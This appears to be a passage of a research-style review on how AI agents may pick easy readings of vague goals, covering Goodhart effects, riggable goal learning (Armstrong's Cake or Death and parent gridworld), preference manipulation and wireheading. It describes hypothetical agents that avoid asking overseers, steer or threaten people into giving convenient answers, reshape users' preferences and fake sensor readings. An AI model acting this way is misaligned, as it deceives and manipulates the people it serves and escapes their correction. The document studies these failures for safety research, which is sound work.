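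The result is different when one reading is much easier than the rest. Suppose the agent knows the ease of every reading, and a fourth reading has an ease of 10 and a true fit of 4. Its estimated total is at least 13, while the others can reach only 12, so it always wins, and its estimated fit is correct on average. The agent knowingly gives up two points of fit for five points of ease, so this is interpretation shopping without the optimizer's curse.

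A minimum standard of fit may not prevent that trade if there are many candidates. Suppose the agent admits only readings with an estimated fit of at least 6, then takes the one that is easiest to satisfy. Suppose also that a hundred very easy readings have a true fit of 4, and that errors in estimated fit are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. Each has only a 2.3 per cent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 90 per cent. Raising the standard to 7.5 would cut that to about 2 per cent, but a good reading with a true fit of 6 would then fail 93 per cent of the time.

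None of this affects de Blanc's corridor or the coin example, where the models are small enough for the agent to calculate exactly how well any given map fits. Errors appear when the agent has to estimate fit from a sample of states. The shopper in the coin example is still overconfident in another way. It treats its choice of reading as a discovery about what the principal wanted, even though it has no false belief about the magnet.

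### Comparing scores under different goals

The optimizer's curse concerns options that can all be measured by the same standard. Rival readings of a goal are different standards, so comparing how easy they are to satisfy requires a common unit. De Blanc's readings have a common unit, but readings of a goal stated as a description may not.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord point out in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that multiplying every number in a utility function by ten doesn't change the preferences it represents. It therefore makes no sense to say, from the functions alone, that Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's preference for beer over vodka. An agent that ignored this when comparing readings of its goal could make one look ten times as easy to satisfy by changing its units.

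One solution is to rescale each function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, a method that *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* calls max-min normalisation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue instead for giving every function the same variance, because they think this comes closest to giving each equal influence. The two methods can recommend different actions. In the example below, both readings already run from 0 to 1, and the agent gives them equal weight.

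| Action | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Total, equal range | Total, equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.38 |
| B | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.24 |
| C | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal ranges, the agent chooses B. The last column uses the equal-variance method, which divides each reading's scores by their standard deviation across the four actions (0.42 for reading 1 and 0.50 for reading 2), and the agent then chooses A. Removing action D, which is useless under both readings, would change that choice to B. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong notes that every method of this kind is open to such effects unless it lets one function decide everything. He had looked for a principled method with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, and wrote that in a certain sense the work had failed.

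The argument that agents will drift toward easy goals depends on a scale on which full success means the same thing for every reading, such as the share of the goal achieved. That is a natural scale for designers to use, but not the only one. If the agent instead rescales each reading so that its best available action scores 1 and its worst 0, all readings are equally easy. If it gives the readings equal variances and measures scores from each reading's average, the best action scores 1.72 under reading 1 and 1.00 under reading 2. The agent would then choose reading 1, even though fewer actions do well under it. Neither method can rescale a trivial reading that every action satisfies equally, because such a reading has no range or variance.

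### Goodhart effects

A related problem is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as one where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and they distinguish four kinds.

The regressional kind of Goodhart's law is closest to the optimizer's curse. If a proxy equals the goal plus some noise, selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. This happens when an agent picks the reading with the highest estimated fit. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable for any inexact measure.

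In the extremal kind, selection pushes the world into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds, such as wind too strong for an instrument to measure accurately. A reading might match the old goal in every state the agent has seen, but differ from it in the unusual states that satisfy the reading most easily.

The causal kind arises when someone's intervention breaks the link, as when a teacher changes students' test scores. The adversarial kind involves a second agent with its own goals. Interpretation shopping can take this form if a principal accepts any reading that fits well enough and lets an agent that prefers easy goals choose one.

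All four kinds assume that the proxy was meant to track some target. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2018) points out that Goodhart's law assumes a coherent goal, which a committee with conflicting aims may not have. He observes that organisations with incoherent or underspecified goals often measure whatever is most convenient, which is close to interpretation shopping.

If none of the admissible readings is the true one, an agent can still misjudge how well a reading preserves its old predictions, but that mistake can't lead it away from the correct goal, because there isn't one. The agent can then be disappointed only if it misjudges how easy the reading is to satisfy, which it may not do when the reading is trivial.

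### How often optimising a proxy backfires

Yudkowsky calls the combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse "Goodhart's curse". An agent that powerfully maximises a proxy tends to find the places where the proxy most overstates the true value, even if it doesn't intend to exploit them. Selection also favours unreliable estimates. In his example, five actions are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Another five would lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a losing one about nine times in ten.

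Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody had convincingly worked out when the curse applies. If the proxy and the goal are jointly normal and positively correlated, the highest proxy value is still the best bet for a high goal value, though the goal value will be less extreme. Later work has identified some of the conditions. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results in which optimising the proxy generally remains useful when extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors.

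Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent a proxy reward in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated ones, and gradually increased how hard it optimised. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, performance on the true reward ended below its peak. In their geometric explanation, the agent at first improves on both rewards, until it reaches the limit of what is possible in that direction. It then has to turn along the boundary, which may lead it away from the true goal. The risk is smaller when the two rewards point in similar directions.

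An easy reading may also leave out part of what the principal wanted. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives an example in which true value is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ be at most 20. The highest possible total is about 6.64, reached with equal amounts of each. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends with a total of about 4.25. People who started with 3 of each, a total of 6, are then worse off, but people who started with 2 of each, a total of 4, are slightly better off. Neth uses the second case against an earlier claim about when proxies do harm, since it shows that dropping beauty from the goal doesn't always leave people worse off than they were.

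*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more pessimistic result. Under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. A less capable agent can still do some good with a proxy that carries little information. On this account, vague goals become more dangerous as agents improve, but an agent that shops for interpretations would see more vagueness only as more readings to choose from.

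An agent that gives fixed weights to the possible readings of its goal can still favour the easy ones. Armstrong argues in *When Goodharting Is Optimal* (2020) that an agent uncertain about its reward function will put its effort into the few candidates that are easy to optimise and not too unlikely, and he compares this to the winner's curse in auctions. Suppose an agent has ten hours and gives a weight of 0.3 to an easy reading that yields one point an hour, and 0.7 to a hard reading that yields 0.2. It expects 0.3 points from an hour on the easy reading and 0.14 from an hour on the hard one, so it spends all ten hours on the easy one, as a shopper would. But it expects a score of 3, while the shopper expects 10, and it would still gain by learning which reading is right.

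Armstrong proposes in *All I know is Goodhart* that designers use their knowledge of Goodhart's law as evidence. If they are confident that maximising a proxy would turn out worse than some default behaviour, they can rule out every candidate for the true goal under which it would turn out better. A commenter objected that the agent would just find a very different way to score well on the proxy, and the evidence against the first way might not apply to it. Armstrong's idea would also count against a reading that is already satisfied, since people seldom ask for what they have. The agent would then give a reading less weight for being easy to satisfy, whereas an agent that shops for interpretations favours the easiest one.

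### Ratings and audit opinions

*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, 2009) models a company that is selling an asset and can obtain ratings from several agencies, then publish only the most favourable. Each agency gives an unbiased estimate of the asset's quality, but the published ratings are too high on average because the seller has selected them.

Shopping inflates ratings more when assets are complex. Agencies largely agree about simple assets, so a seller gains little by asking for another rating. They disagree more about complex ones, and at some point shopping becomes worthwhile. The optimizer's curse gives a rough size for the effect. If two agencies make independent normal errors, the higher rating is inflated by an average of 0.56 of the errors' standard deviation, so doubling that standard deviation doubles the inflation. With three agencies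 the figure is 0.85, which fits Skreta and Veldkamp's conclusion that more competition among agencies would aggravate the problem.

The model assumes that investors take published ratings at face value. Investors who understood the selection could adjust the ratings downward, much as shrinkage does. Skreta and Veldkamp also consider having investors commission the ratings. This reduces the bias, but too few people might be willing to pay for information.

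Companies may shop for auditors in a similar way, by replacing one who is likely to criticise their accounts. Early evidence suggested that this didn't work. Chow and Rice, in *Qualified Audit Opinions and Auditor Switching* (1982), found that American companies were more likely to change auditors after a qualified opinion (one that records reservations about the accounts). But those that switched were no more likely to get a clean opinion the following year than those that kept their auditor.

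Clive Lennox argued in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (2000) that this was the wrong comparison. A company in trouble may receive a poor opinion from any auditor, so its opinion should be compared with the one it would have received if it had made the opposite decision about whether to switch auditors. Lennox estimated these alternative opinions for British companies and found that more of them would have been unfavourable. This suggests that companies were shopping successfully, in some cases by keeping a lenient auditor. His conclusion depends on how well his statistical model predicts opinions that no auditor gave. In *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* (2016), Newton and colleagues applied his approach to auditors' opinions on American companies' internal controls and also found signs of shopping, particularly where auditors faced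 more competition.

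## Agents that steer what they learn about their goal

An agent that learns its goal from other people can influence what it learns by choosing whom to ask, much as a company can change auditors even though it can't dictate the next opinion. The agent has several candidate goals and a rule, set by its designers, for deciding among them based on evidence. But the agent's actions determine much of that evidence, and it may prefer evidence that points to an easy goal. Of the problems researchers have formalized mathematically, this is probably the closest to interpretation shopping.

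### Cake or Death

The main example in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) comes from a comedy sketch by Eddie Izzard. An agent thinks its goal is equally likely to be baking cakes or killing people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it earns one point per cake if the goal is baking, or one point per death if the goal is killing. Before acting, it can ask its programmers, whose answer will settle which goal is right.

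By its own standards, the agent should ask. If the answer is "cake", it will bake a cake and score 1. If the answer is "death", it will cause three deaths and score 3. The two answers are equally likely, so its expected score if it asks is 2. If it didn't ask, it would cause three deaths and expect only 1.5, because it would have half a chance of scoring 3.

Armstrong's naive agent decides not to ask. It knows it would act on the answer, but it scores the results with its current half-and-half weights. The cake it would bake after hearing "cake" is worth 0.5, and the three deaths it would cause after hearing "death" are worth 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average, compared with 1.5 for not asking. In effect, the agent judges its future actions by its current values, like the realistic agents that Everitt and colleagues describe.

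The remedy is to let the weights depend on the world the agent ends up in. If w is a possible world, e the evidence so far, and C(u) the fact that u is the correct utility function, the agent should

choose a to maximise Σ_w P(w | e, a) Σ_u u(w) P(C(u) | w).

The naive agent uses P(C(u) | e, a) as the last term, which stays at one half no matter what the programmers answer. Armstrong says this mistake is obvious in a toy model but easy to make elsewhere without noticing.

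The corrected agent can still go wrong. Suppose it has worked out that the programmers will answer "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't, its weights stay at one half each, it causes three deaths, and it expects 1.5. So it doesn't ask. The numbers are the same as before, but this agent scores the future correctly and avoids the question because the answer would commit it to the harder goal. Its rule allows this because the weights change only when someone actually answers, not when the agent predicts the answer. If it could make three cakes or cause one death, it would want the answer to be "cake" and would give up some utility to arrange it.

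Armstrong lists some ways a capable agent could influence the answer. It could pick a particular person to ask, wait until that person was tired, or use deliberately ambiguous language. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answer it wanted.

### Conservation of expected ethics

An agent that updates its beliefs correctly can't expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction. If it is about to learn whether o is true, its average later probability for a hypothesis h is

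P(h | o) P(o) + P(h | ¬o) P(¬o) = P(h),

which is the probability it started with. Someone who is certain that tomorrow's test result will convince them should be convinced today. Armstrong proposes that goals should obey the same rule, which he calls "conservation of expected ethics":

E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u)) for every utility function u and every action a.

The rule still lets the agent learn. If "cake" and "death" are equally likely answers, asking moves the weight on cake from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, which still averages 0.5. But if the agent knows the answer will be "cake", asking moves the weight from 0.5 to 1 for certain, which the rule forbids. An agent that obeyed the rule would already have given cake a weight of 1, so it would gain nothing by avoiding the question.

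However, the rule has a gap. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will learn which is the easy option before it acts. It plans to make three of whichever is easy, and it expects to score 1.5 because that option has an even chance of being right. Now suppose a reliable source offers to tell it that the right goal is the hard one. If the agent knew this, it would make one of the hard option and score 1, so it would prefer not to be told.

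The news wouldn't change the weight on cake, because the agent doesn't yet know whether cake is the hard option. Both goals stay at 0.5 and the agent satisfies the rule while it avoids the truth. Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition so that it holds given any fact h:

E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h).

Given that cake is easy, hearing the source would lower the weight on cake from 0.5 to 0. The stricter rule requires the agent to have already made that change, so it can't gain by refusing to listen.

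This agent comes very close to interpretation shopping. The information it avoids would show only that the easy reading of its goal is wrong, and isn't specific to cake or death. The shopper with the coin under a lid avoided looking for the same reason.

Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that met the stricter condition, and he thought it might be too strong to be useful. His alternative is an agent that is indifferent to changes in its goal. When a signal tells it to switch from utility function u to v, its utility becomes

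v − E(v | u → v) + E(u | u → u),

where u → v means that the switch happens and u → u that something blocks it. The agent loses what it expects to score under the new goal and gains what it would have expected under the old one. If it expects 3 under v and only 1 under u, its expected total after switching is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so it has no reason to want the easier goal or to resist a harder one. The price is that the agent gives no thought to its later goals. It would destroy something it will soon value a great deal in return for a tiny gain now.

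### Asking a parent

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) puts the problem in a more general form. The agent takes n actions and receives an observation after each. This sequence of actions and observations is its history, hₙ. A reward function R assigns a number to each complete history, as a utility function would. A learning process ρ gives the probability of each candidate reward function given a complete history, written P(R | hₙ, ρ).

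In the running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the answer determines the child's goal. Banking is easier, so the child gets a reward of 10 under the banker goal and 1 under the doctor goal. The child always treats a given answer the same way, but the quality of the learning process depends on what the child expects the parents to say.

| What the child expects | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
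|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

A process is riggable if the agent can push its expected goal in some direction by choosing what to do. To state this exactly, let e(hₙ) be the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by the probabilities that ρ gives them after history hₙ. Let π be the agent's policy, a plan for what to do after each history, and let ξ be its prior beliefs about its environment. The process is unriggable if, after every partial history hₘ,

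Σ P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) e(hₙ), summed over complete histories,

is the same for every policy π. This is conservation of expected ethics applied to whole policies.

An uninfluenceable process meets a stronger requirement. The environment μ must determine the goal, or at least its probability, so that all the agent can do is find out which environment it is in. Formally, there must be some rule η linking environments to goals such that

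P(R | hₙ, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | hₙ, ξ).

Such a rule exists when the parents agree, because the right career is the one they agree on. No such rule exists when they answer independently, because the mother might say banker and the father doctor. In that world, a child who asks the mother becomes certain of banking, and a child who asks the father becomes certain of medicine. For both children to be right, η would have to assign two different goals to the same world, which it can't do. The child's choice of parent therefore partly determines the goal.

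Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, one can construct a larger set of environments in which an uninfluenceable process has the same expected rewards and therefore the same best policies. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains this with a ghost that has its own opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. To the child, this world looks the same as the one with two independent parents, but there is now a single fact to discover, the ghost's opinion.

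The two worlds give different results if the child gets more information. Suppose it finds the mother's diary, which says she favours banking. With independent parents, the child can now guarantee the answer "banker" by asking her, or ask the father, whose answer is still uncertain, so the process has become riggable. With the ghost, the mother's own views don't matter, and finding the ghost's diary would change what the child expected from both parents equally. An unriggable but influenceable process therefore depends on the agent's ignorance, and will probably become riggable as the agent gets better at predicting people.

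Some procedures that look careful can also be rigged. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the 2020 paper, describes an AI that must learn whether people prefer cake or death from two guards, one of whom always lies. In one procedure, the AI works out which guard is truthful and, once certain, asks that guard and accepts the answer. But an AI that is nearly sure which guard is truthful, and expects an inconvenient answer, could stop just short of certainty and never have to ask. In another procedure, the AI asks a random guard at once and accepts the answer. This is a proper learning process, although the guard may be the liar. In a third, the AI writes "cake" or "death" on the ground and adopts whatever is written there. This is also formally a learning process, because it assigns a goal to every history, but the AI picks its own goal.

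### Paying to learn the easier goal

A child who can rig the answer may do so even when this lowers its score under both goals. Suppose the mother will say banker, the father will say doctor, and asking the mother loses the child one point whichever career is right. If the child asks the mother, it learns the banker goal and scores 10 − 1 = 9. If it asks the father, it learns the doctor goal and scores 1. The child therefore asks the mother, even though asking the father would have scored 10 instead of 9 by the banker goal, and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor goal.

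Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, meaning that another policy is sure to do better by every candidate goal. They prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never does this. If the process is riggable, there is always a way to replace each candidate reward function with another so that the agent's best policy sacrifices reward with certainty.

The proof constructs the relabelling from a point where two actions, a and a′, lead to different expected goals. Every riggable process has such a point. In a simple case, a leads to goal 1 and a′ leads to goal 2. The relabelling replaces goal 1 with a reward function that gives 1 after a and 2 after a′, and replaces goal 2 with one that gives −1 after a and 0 after a′. Under both reward functions, a′ scores one point more than a. But the agent takes a, because it will then learn goal 1 and score 1, whereas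 if it took a′ it would learn goal 2 and score 0.

The theorem implies that a riggable process can't be trusted just because it behaves well with one set of goals, since the same process would misbehave with another. It doesn't imply that every riggable agent will waste reward with the goals it actually has. In the original parent example, the child loses nothing by asking the mother.

### Losing at chess on purpose

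An unriggable process can also go badly wrong. In another of their examples, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide which side it plays. Its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals, so that it will want black to win if it plays white, and white to win if it plays black.

The agent has an even chance of wanting white to win whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains by swapping, because it is much easier to lose a competitive game deliberately than to win one. An agent that won 60 per cent of the games it tried to win could expect a score of about 0.6 if its goal was to win, and nearly 1 if its goal was to lose.

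The plain form of conservation of expected ethics fails to detect this for the same reason that it failed to detect the agent avoiding bad news. It averages over the circumstances, which hides how the goal is paired with them. Armstrong's stricter condition detects it because, given that the coin lands heads, the chance that the agent will want white to win is 1 without the swap and 0 with it.

### The gridworld experiments

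Armstrong and colleagues tested the parent example in a four-by-three grid. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother is two squares east. A pile of money, worth 10 under the banker goal, is one square north of the start, and a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor goal, is one square south. Each turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward under either goal. The first parent the agent visits determines its goal, and an agent that visits neither gives the two goals equal weight. An episode ends when the agent reaches the money or the stethoscope, walks into a wall, or has taken ten steps.

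They trained the agents with Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will lead to, and ran each set-up 1,000 times. They compared the standard agent, which followed the learning process described earlier, with an agent whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked. They counted the mother's answer as the true goal for both. The table gives the value of the best policy in each case.

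| What the agents expect | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own reckoning | Its true score | Score of the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations of answers equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
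| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, both agents know from the start that the mother will say banker. The comparison agent goes straight to the money in one turn. The standard agent takes five turns, because its goal becomes banking only after it visits her. Going straight north would have been better under both goals, so this is a small example of sacrificing reward with certainty.

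The second case is the sophisticated version of Cake or Death. The standard agent could predict that either parent would say doctor, but because it hasn't asked, it still gives banking a weight of one half and values the money at 5. It takes the money for a nominal score of 4.9, but its true score is only the penalty for one step.

In the third case, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer, not because it is after an easier goal. He is no more likely than the mother to say banker. The agent scores 9.7 or 0.7 by his answer, an average of 5.2, but half the time the mother would have disagreed, and then its true score is −0.3. Its true average is therefore 2.45. An agent that ignored both parents and went straight for the money would have had a true average of 4.9, so the standard agent did worse by learning from the father than it would have done by learning nothing.

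These results illustrate the theory more than they test it. The grid is small enough to work out every score by hand, and the training only confirms that an ordinary learning algorithm finds these policies. The low true scores in the second and third cases also depend on the experimenters' decision to treat the mother as the authority.

### What the answer would have been

The comparison agent is an example of a general repair that Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. If designers tell an agent to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't influence the goal. If they tell it to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write the reward itself. The repair is to tell it to maximise the reward that would have been there in an hour if they had never switched it on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but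 it would learn nothing from that note about what would otherwise have been there.

To apply this to any learning process, the designers choose a default policy π. For each possible environment, they ask which histories that policy would have produced and which goals the original process would have drawn from them:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ P(hₙ | π, μ) P(R | hₙ, ρ), summed over complete histories.

The result depends only on the environment, so the new process is always uninfluenceable. In the gridworld, the default policy was to walk east to the mother, so her answer became the standard.

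How well the repair works depends on the default policy the designers choose. If they had chosen to walk west, the father would have been the authority. If they had chosen a policy that walked into a wall without meeting anyone, the goal would have remained an even mixture of banking and medicine, whatever the parents thought. The agent must also work out what would have happened under the default policy, which is simple in a grid with four possible environments and much harder in a world containing people.

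A further objection, from a commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning*, is that the whole approach is most likely a dead end. Suppose the learning process always assigns the same goal, which is for the agent's teacher to smile. The process is uninfluenceable, since nothing the agent does can change the goal, but the agent has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. The objection is valid, but it concerns a goal that the designers chose badly, and uninfluenceable learning only stops the agent from steering towards an easy goal itself.

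Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can affect what they decide. To avoid this, designers would have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance and lose the chance to correct the process later. The paper leaves open whether a compromise could be nearly unriggable and still easy to modify.

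### Whether assistance games avoid rigging

In comments on Armstrong's post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that a well-designed agent would have no motive to rig its learning. His argument concerned assistance games, in which a human and an AI assistant share a reward function that only the human knows. He pointed out that such a game has a true reward function by construction. An optimal assistant must treat that function as an unknown fact and conserve expected evidence about it, so a policy that rigged the learning couldn't be optimal.

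Shah agreed that rigging would occur in a different design, in which one part of a system is trained to maximise whatever goal a second, fixed part infers. The first part could learn things the second didn't know and use them to steer the second towards inferring a goal that was "easy to maximize". In an assistance game, the assistant instead maximises expected reward under its prior, the probabilities it initially assigns to the possible reward functions. This prior serves the same purpose as the fixed weights that kept an agent from shopping for an interpretation.

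Armstrong replied in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that a prior and an update rule aren't enough. An agent could start with even odds on cake and death and update on what its programmer says, and this would be entirely riggable, because it could influence the programmer. He also showed that one can describe rigging as honest pursuit of a compound goal:

R = I_cake R_cake + I_death R_death,

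where I_cake is 1 if the human says "cake" and 0 otherwise, and I_death works the same way. An agent with this goal will try to make the human say "death" if death is easier, and it isn't mistaken about its goal. Excluding compound goals wouldn't help, since some legitimate ones have the same form. A doctor should operate if the patient consents and not otherwise, and may properly try to persuade the patient.

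In his most worrying case, people refuse heroin when an AI asks them first, but ask for more once the AI has forced it on them. An AI that assumes people know their own reward function has to find a function that fits both facts. One candidate rewards the AI for withholding heroin from people it asked first and for supplying heroin to people it forced to take it. The AI could then force heroin on people while updating its beliefs correctly.

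Shah replied that he had meant only that an optimal assistant wouldn't rig its learning relative to the game's own prior, and he accepted that a bad prior or update rule would lead to bad behaviour. Armstrong conceded that there is no rigging if the AI is learning about things it truly can't influence. So they agreed about the mathematics. An assistance game removes the incentive to steer the evidence, but someone still has to specify how human behaviour relates to human preferences, and an error in that specification can make an easy goal look like the right one.

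Later work mostly keeps this division. *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents a scalable method for playing assistance games and states that these games remove the incentive for deception because the assistant's performance depends on the true reward and not on human feedback. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the first efficient learning algorithms with proven guarantees for repeated assistance games. In each round, the human sees a current preference and acts, and the assistant responds to the action without seeing the preference. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned.

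That guarantee assumes that the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if preferences can depend on earlier rounds, what the pair can learn is fundamentally limited. Their proof lets an adversary choose the preferences, which is a harsher case than a person whose tastes shift a little under an assistant's influence. But the guarantee still needs an assumption close to the one Armstrong and Shah agreed on, that the agent can't influence its goal.

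Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study AI systems that can change the preferences they are meant to satisfy. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. He hates this at first and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores further exposure at +100. If the AI maximises Bob's total satisfaction over more than two steps, scoring each step by his preferences at the time, its best policy is always to show him the theories. The AI changes what Bob wants to something it can easily supply, without misreading or manipulating any evidence about what he wants.

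Holding the AI to Bob's initial preferences would protect him here, but it would also keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining the AI's objective when preferences can change, and found that each one either risked undesirable influence or made the AI so cautious that it would often do nothing.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, examine the danger of keeping AI's goals fixed across a whole society. They repeat a warning from earlier research that AI agents may acquire hidden incentives to make people's preferences more predictable. In their simulations, each user has an assistant that models the user's values as a running average of the past. At each step the assistant pulls the user's values some way towards that model, while social conditions keep changing. An assistant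 that pulls with constant strength can hold its user to outdated values, and Tomašev and colleagues recommend alignment that adapts over time. The simulations rest on simple assumptions and aren't evidence about actual users, but they do show a drawback of the obvious defence against rigging, since nobody can update a goal that nobody can influence.

### When no evidence would settle the goal

In all of these examples, some event could settle what the goal is, such as a parent's answer or a coin toss. After the agent's world model changes, there may be no such event. For example, if the agent asked the people who wanted diamonds whether carbon-14 counts, they would be making a new decision rather than discovering what they had meant.

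The results about rigging apply directly when evidence exists, such as a record of which pole of the magnet was on the heads side of the coin. When there is no evidence, an agent that keeps fixed weights on the readings counts as uninfluenceable, because nothing it does changes those weights.

A shopper breaks the tie between readings itself. The formalism can represent this with an added action, "adopt reading φ", which makes φ the goal with certainty. The shopper is then like the AI that writes "cake" or "death" on the ground and adopts what it has written. It can rig its learning process completely. If adopting the easy reading lost it one point under every reading, it would still adopt that reading whenever the easier goal gained it more than one point, just as the child accepts a penalty to ask the mother.

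Without an authority like the mother in the gridworld, there is no true score to measure the damage against. The counterfactual repair has the same problem because it needs a default policy that would have led to one reading or the other. If the two mappings were perfectly symmetrical, the designers' choice of default would be as arbitrary as a choice of mapping, although they could make it without knowing which mapping the agent would find easier.

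A learning process is defined over histories, as Hibbard's utility functions are, so in principle it could avoid the crisis altogether. In practice, designers would describe the process in words such as "ask" and "mother", and Armstrong and colleagues accept that defining such words could require solving the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols come to refer to things. An agent that adopts a new model of the world has to find the mother in it again. If two things in the new model fit her description equally well, the agent can ask whichever one will say "banker".

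## Reading an outside goal as a goal about one's own inputs

When an agent can't easily find what its goal refers to in a new model of the world, it could decide that the goal was always about its own inputs, which it still has, and then arrange to receive inputs that satisfy it. This would be a route to wireheading, in which an agent gets a high measured reward by acting on the measurement instead of on what it was meant to measure.

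The term "wireheading" comes from experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. As Hibbard recounts in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), they put wires into rats' brains and gave the rats a lever that switched on a current. If the wire led to a reward centre, the rats went to great lengths to press the lever. In later experiments, rats chose the current over food to the point of starvation.

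In *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong counts an AI as wireheading only if the measurement it manipulates is narrow compared with the goal. Suppose an AI has the task of raising air pressure. It wireheads if it rewrites its reward counter, or if it builds a small dome around every barometer and pumps in air. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be a disaster, but it isn't a clear case of wireheading, because the AI would be changing the whole atmosphere and not just the measurement. The boundary is blurred, since the domes could grow until they merge into one around the planet. It also depends on the true goal, since building the domes wouldn't be wireheading if people wanted only high barometer readings.

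An agent that has reinterpreted its goal as high sensor readings would therefore count the domes as a success. A change of world model gives it an opportunity to reinterpret the goal this way, because a goal about inputs needs no translation as long as the agent keeps the same sensors. De Blanc notes that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an ideal agent, avoids ontological crises by always maximising the values in its reward channel. He rejects this approach partly because a reward signal comes from an external system that the agent may try to manipulate, but an agent that shops for interpretations would favour a goal it could satisfy that way.

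### Three readings of "20 degrees"

Suppose an agent's goal is to "keep the room at 20 degrees". After its model changes, the agent finds that the goal could be about the air in the room, the thermometer on the wall, or its own record of the thermometer's readings. All three agree as long as the thermometer works and nobody edits the record.

Suppose also that the agent can do only one thing at a time. It can run a weak heater, shine a lamp on the thermometer or write "20" in the record. The table gives the share of hours in which each action would satisfy each reading of the goal.

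| Action | Room | Thermometer | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the heater | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Shine the lamp on the thermometer | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Write "20" in the record | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

A shopper decides that its goal is about the record and writes "20" every hour. An agent that divides fixed weights between the room and the record will run the heater even if it isn't sure that the goal is about the room, as long as the room has a weight of more than 2/9, or about 22 per cent.

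### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) analysed agents that can control their own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" between an agent and its environment. At each step, the agent takes an ordinary action and also gives the box a program. The box runs the program on the environment's output and passes the result to the agent. At first, the box passes everything through unchanged.

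A reinforcement-learning agent tries to maximise a reward, between 0 and 1, that arrives as part of its inputs. Let p be the probability it gives to the box being there, and let r̄ be the reward it expects if it doesn't use the box. If it programs the box to report a reward of 1, it can expect at least p. If it doesn't, it can expect at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), where the second term generously assumes a perfect reward whenever there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

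p > p × r̄ + (1 − p), or equivalently p > 1/(2 − r̄).

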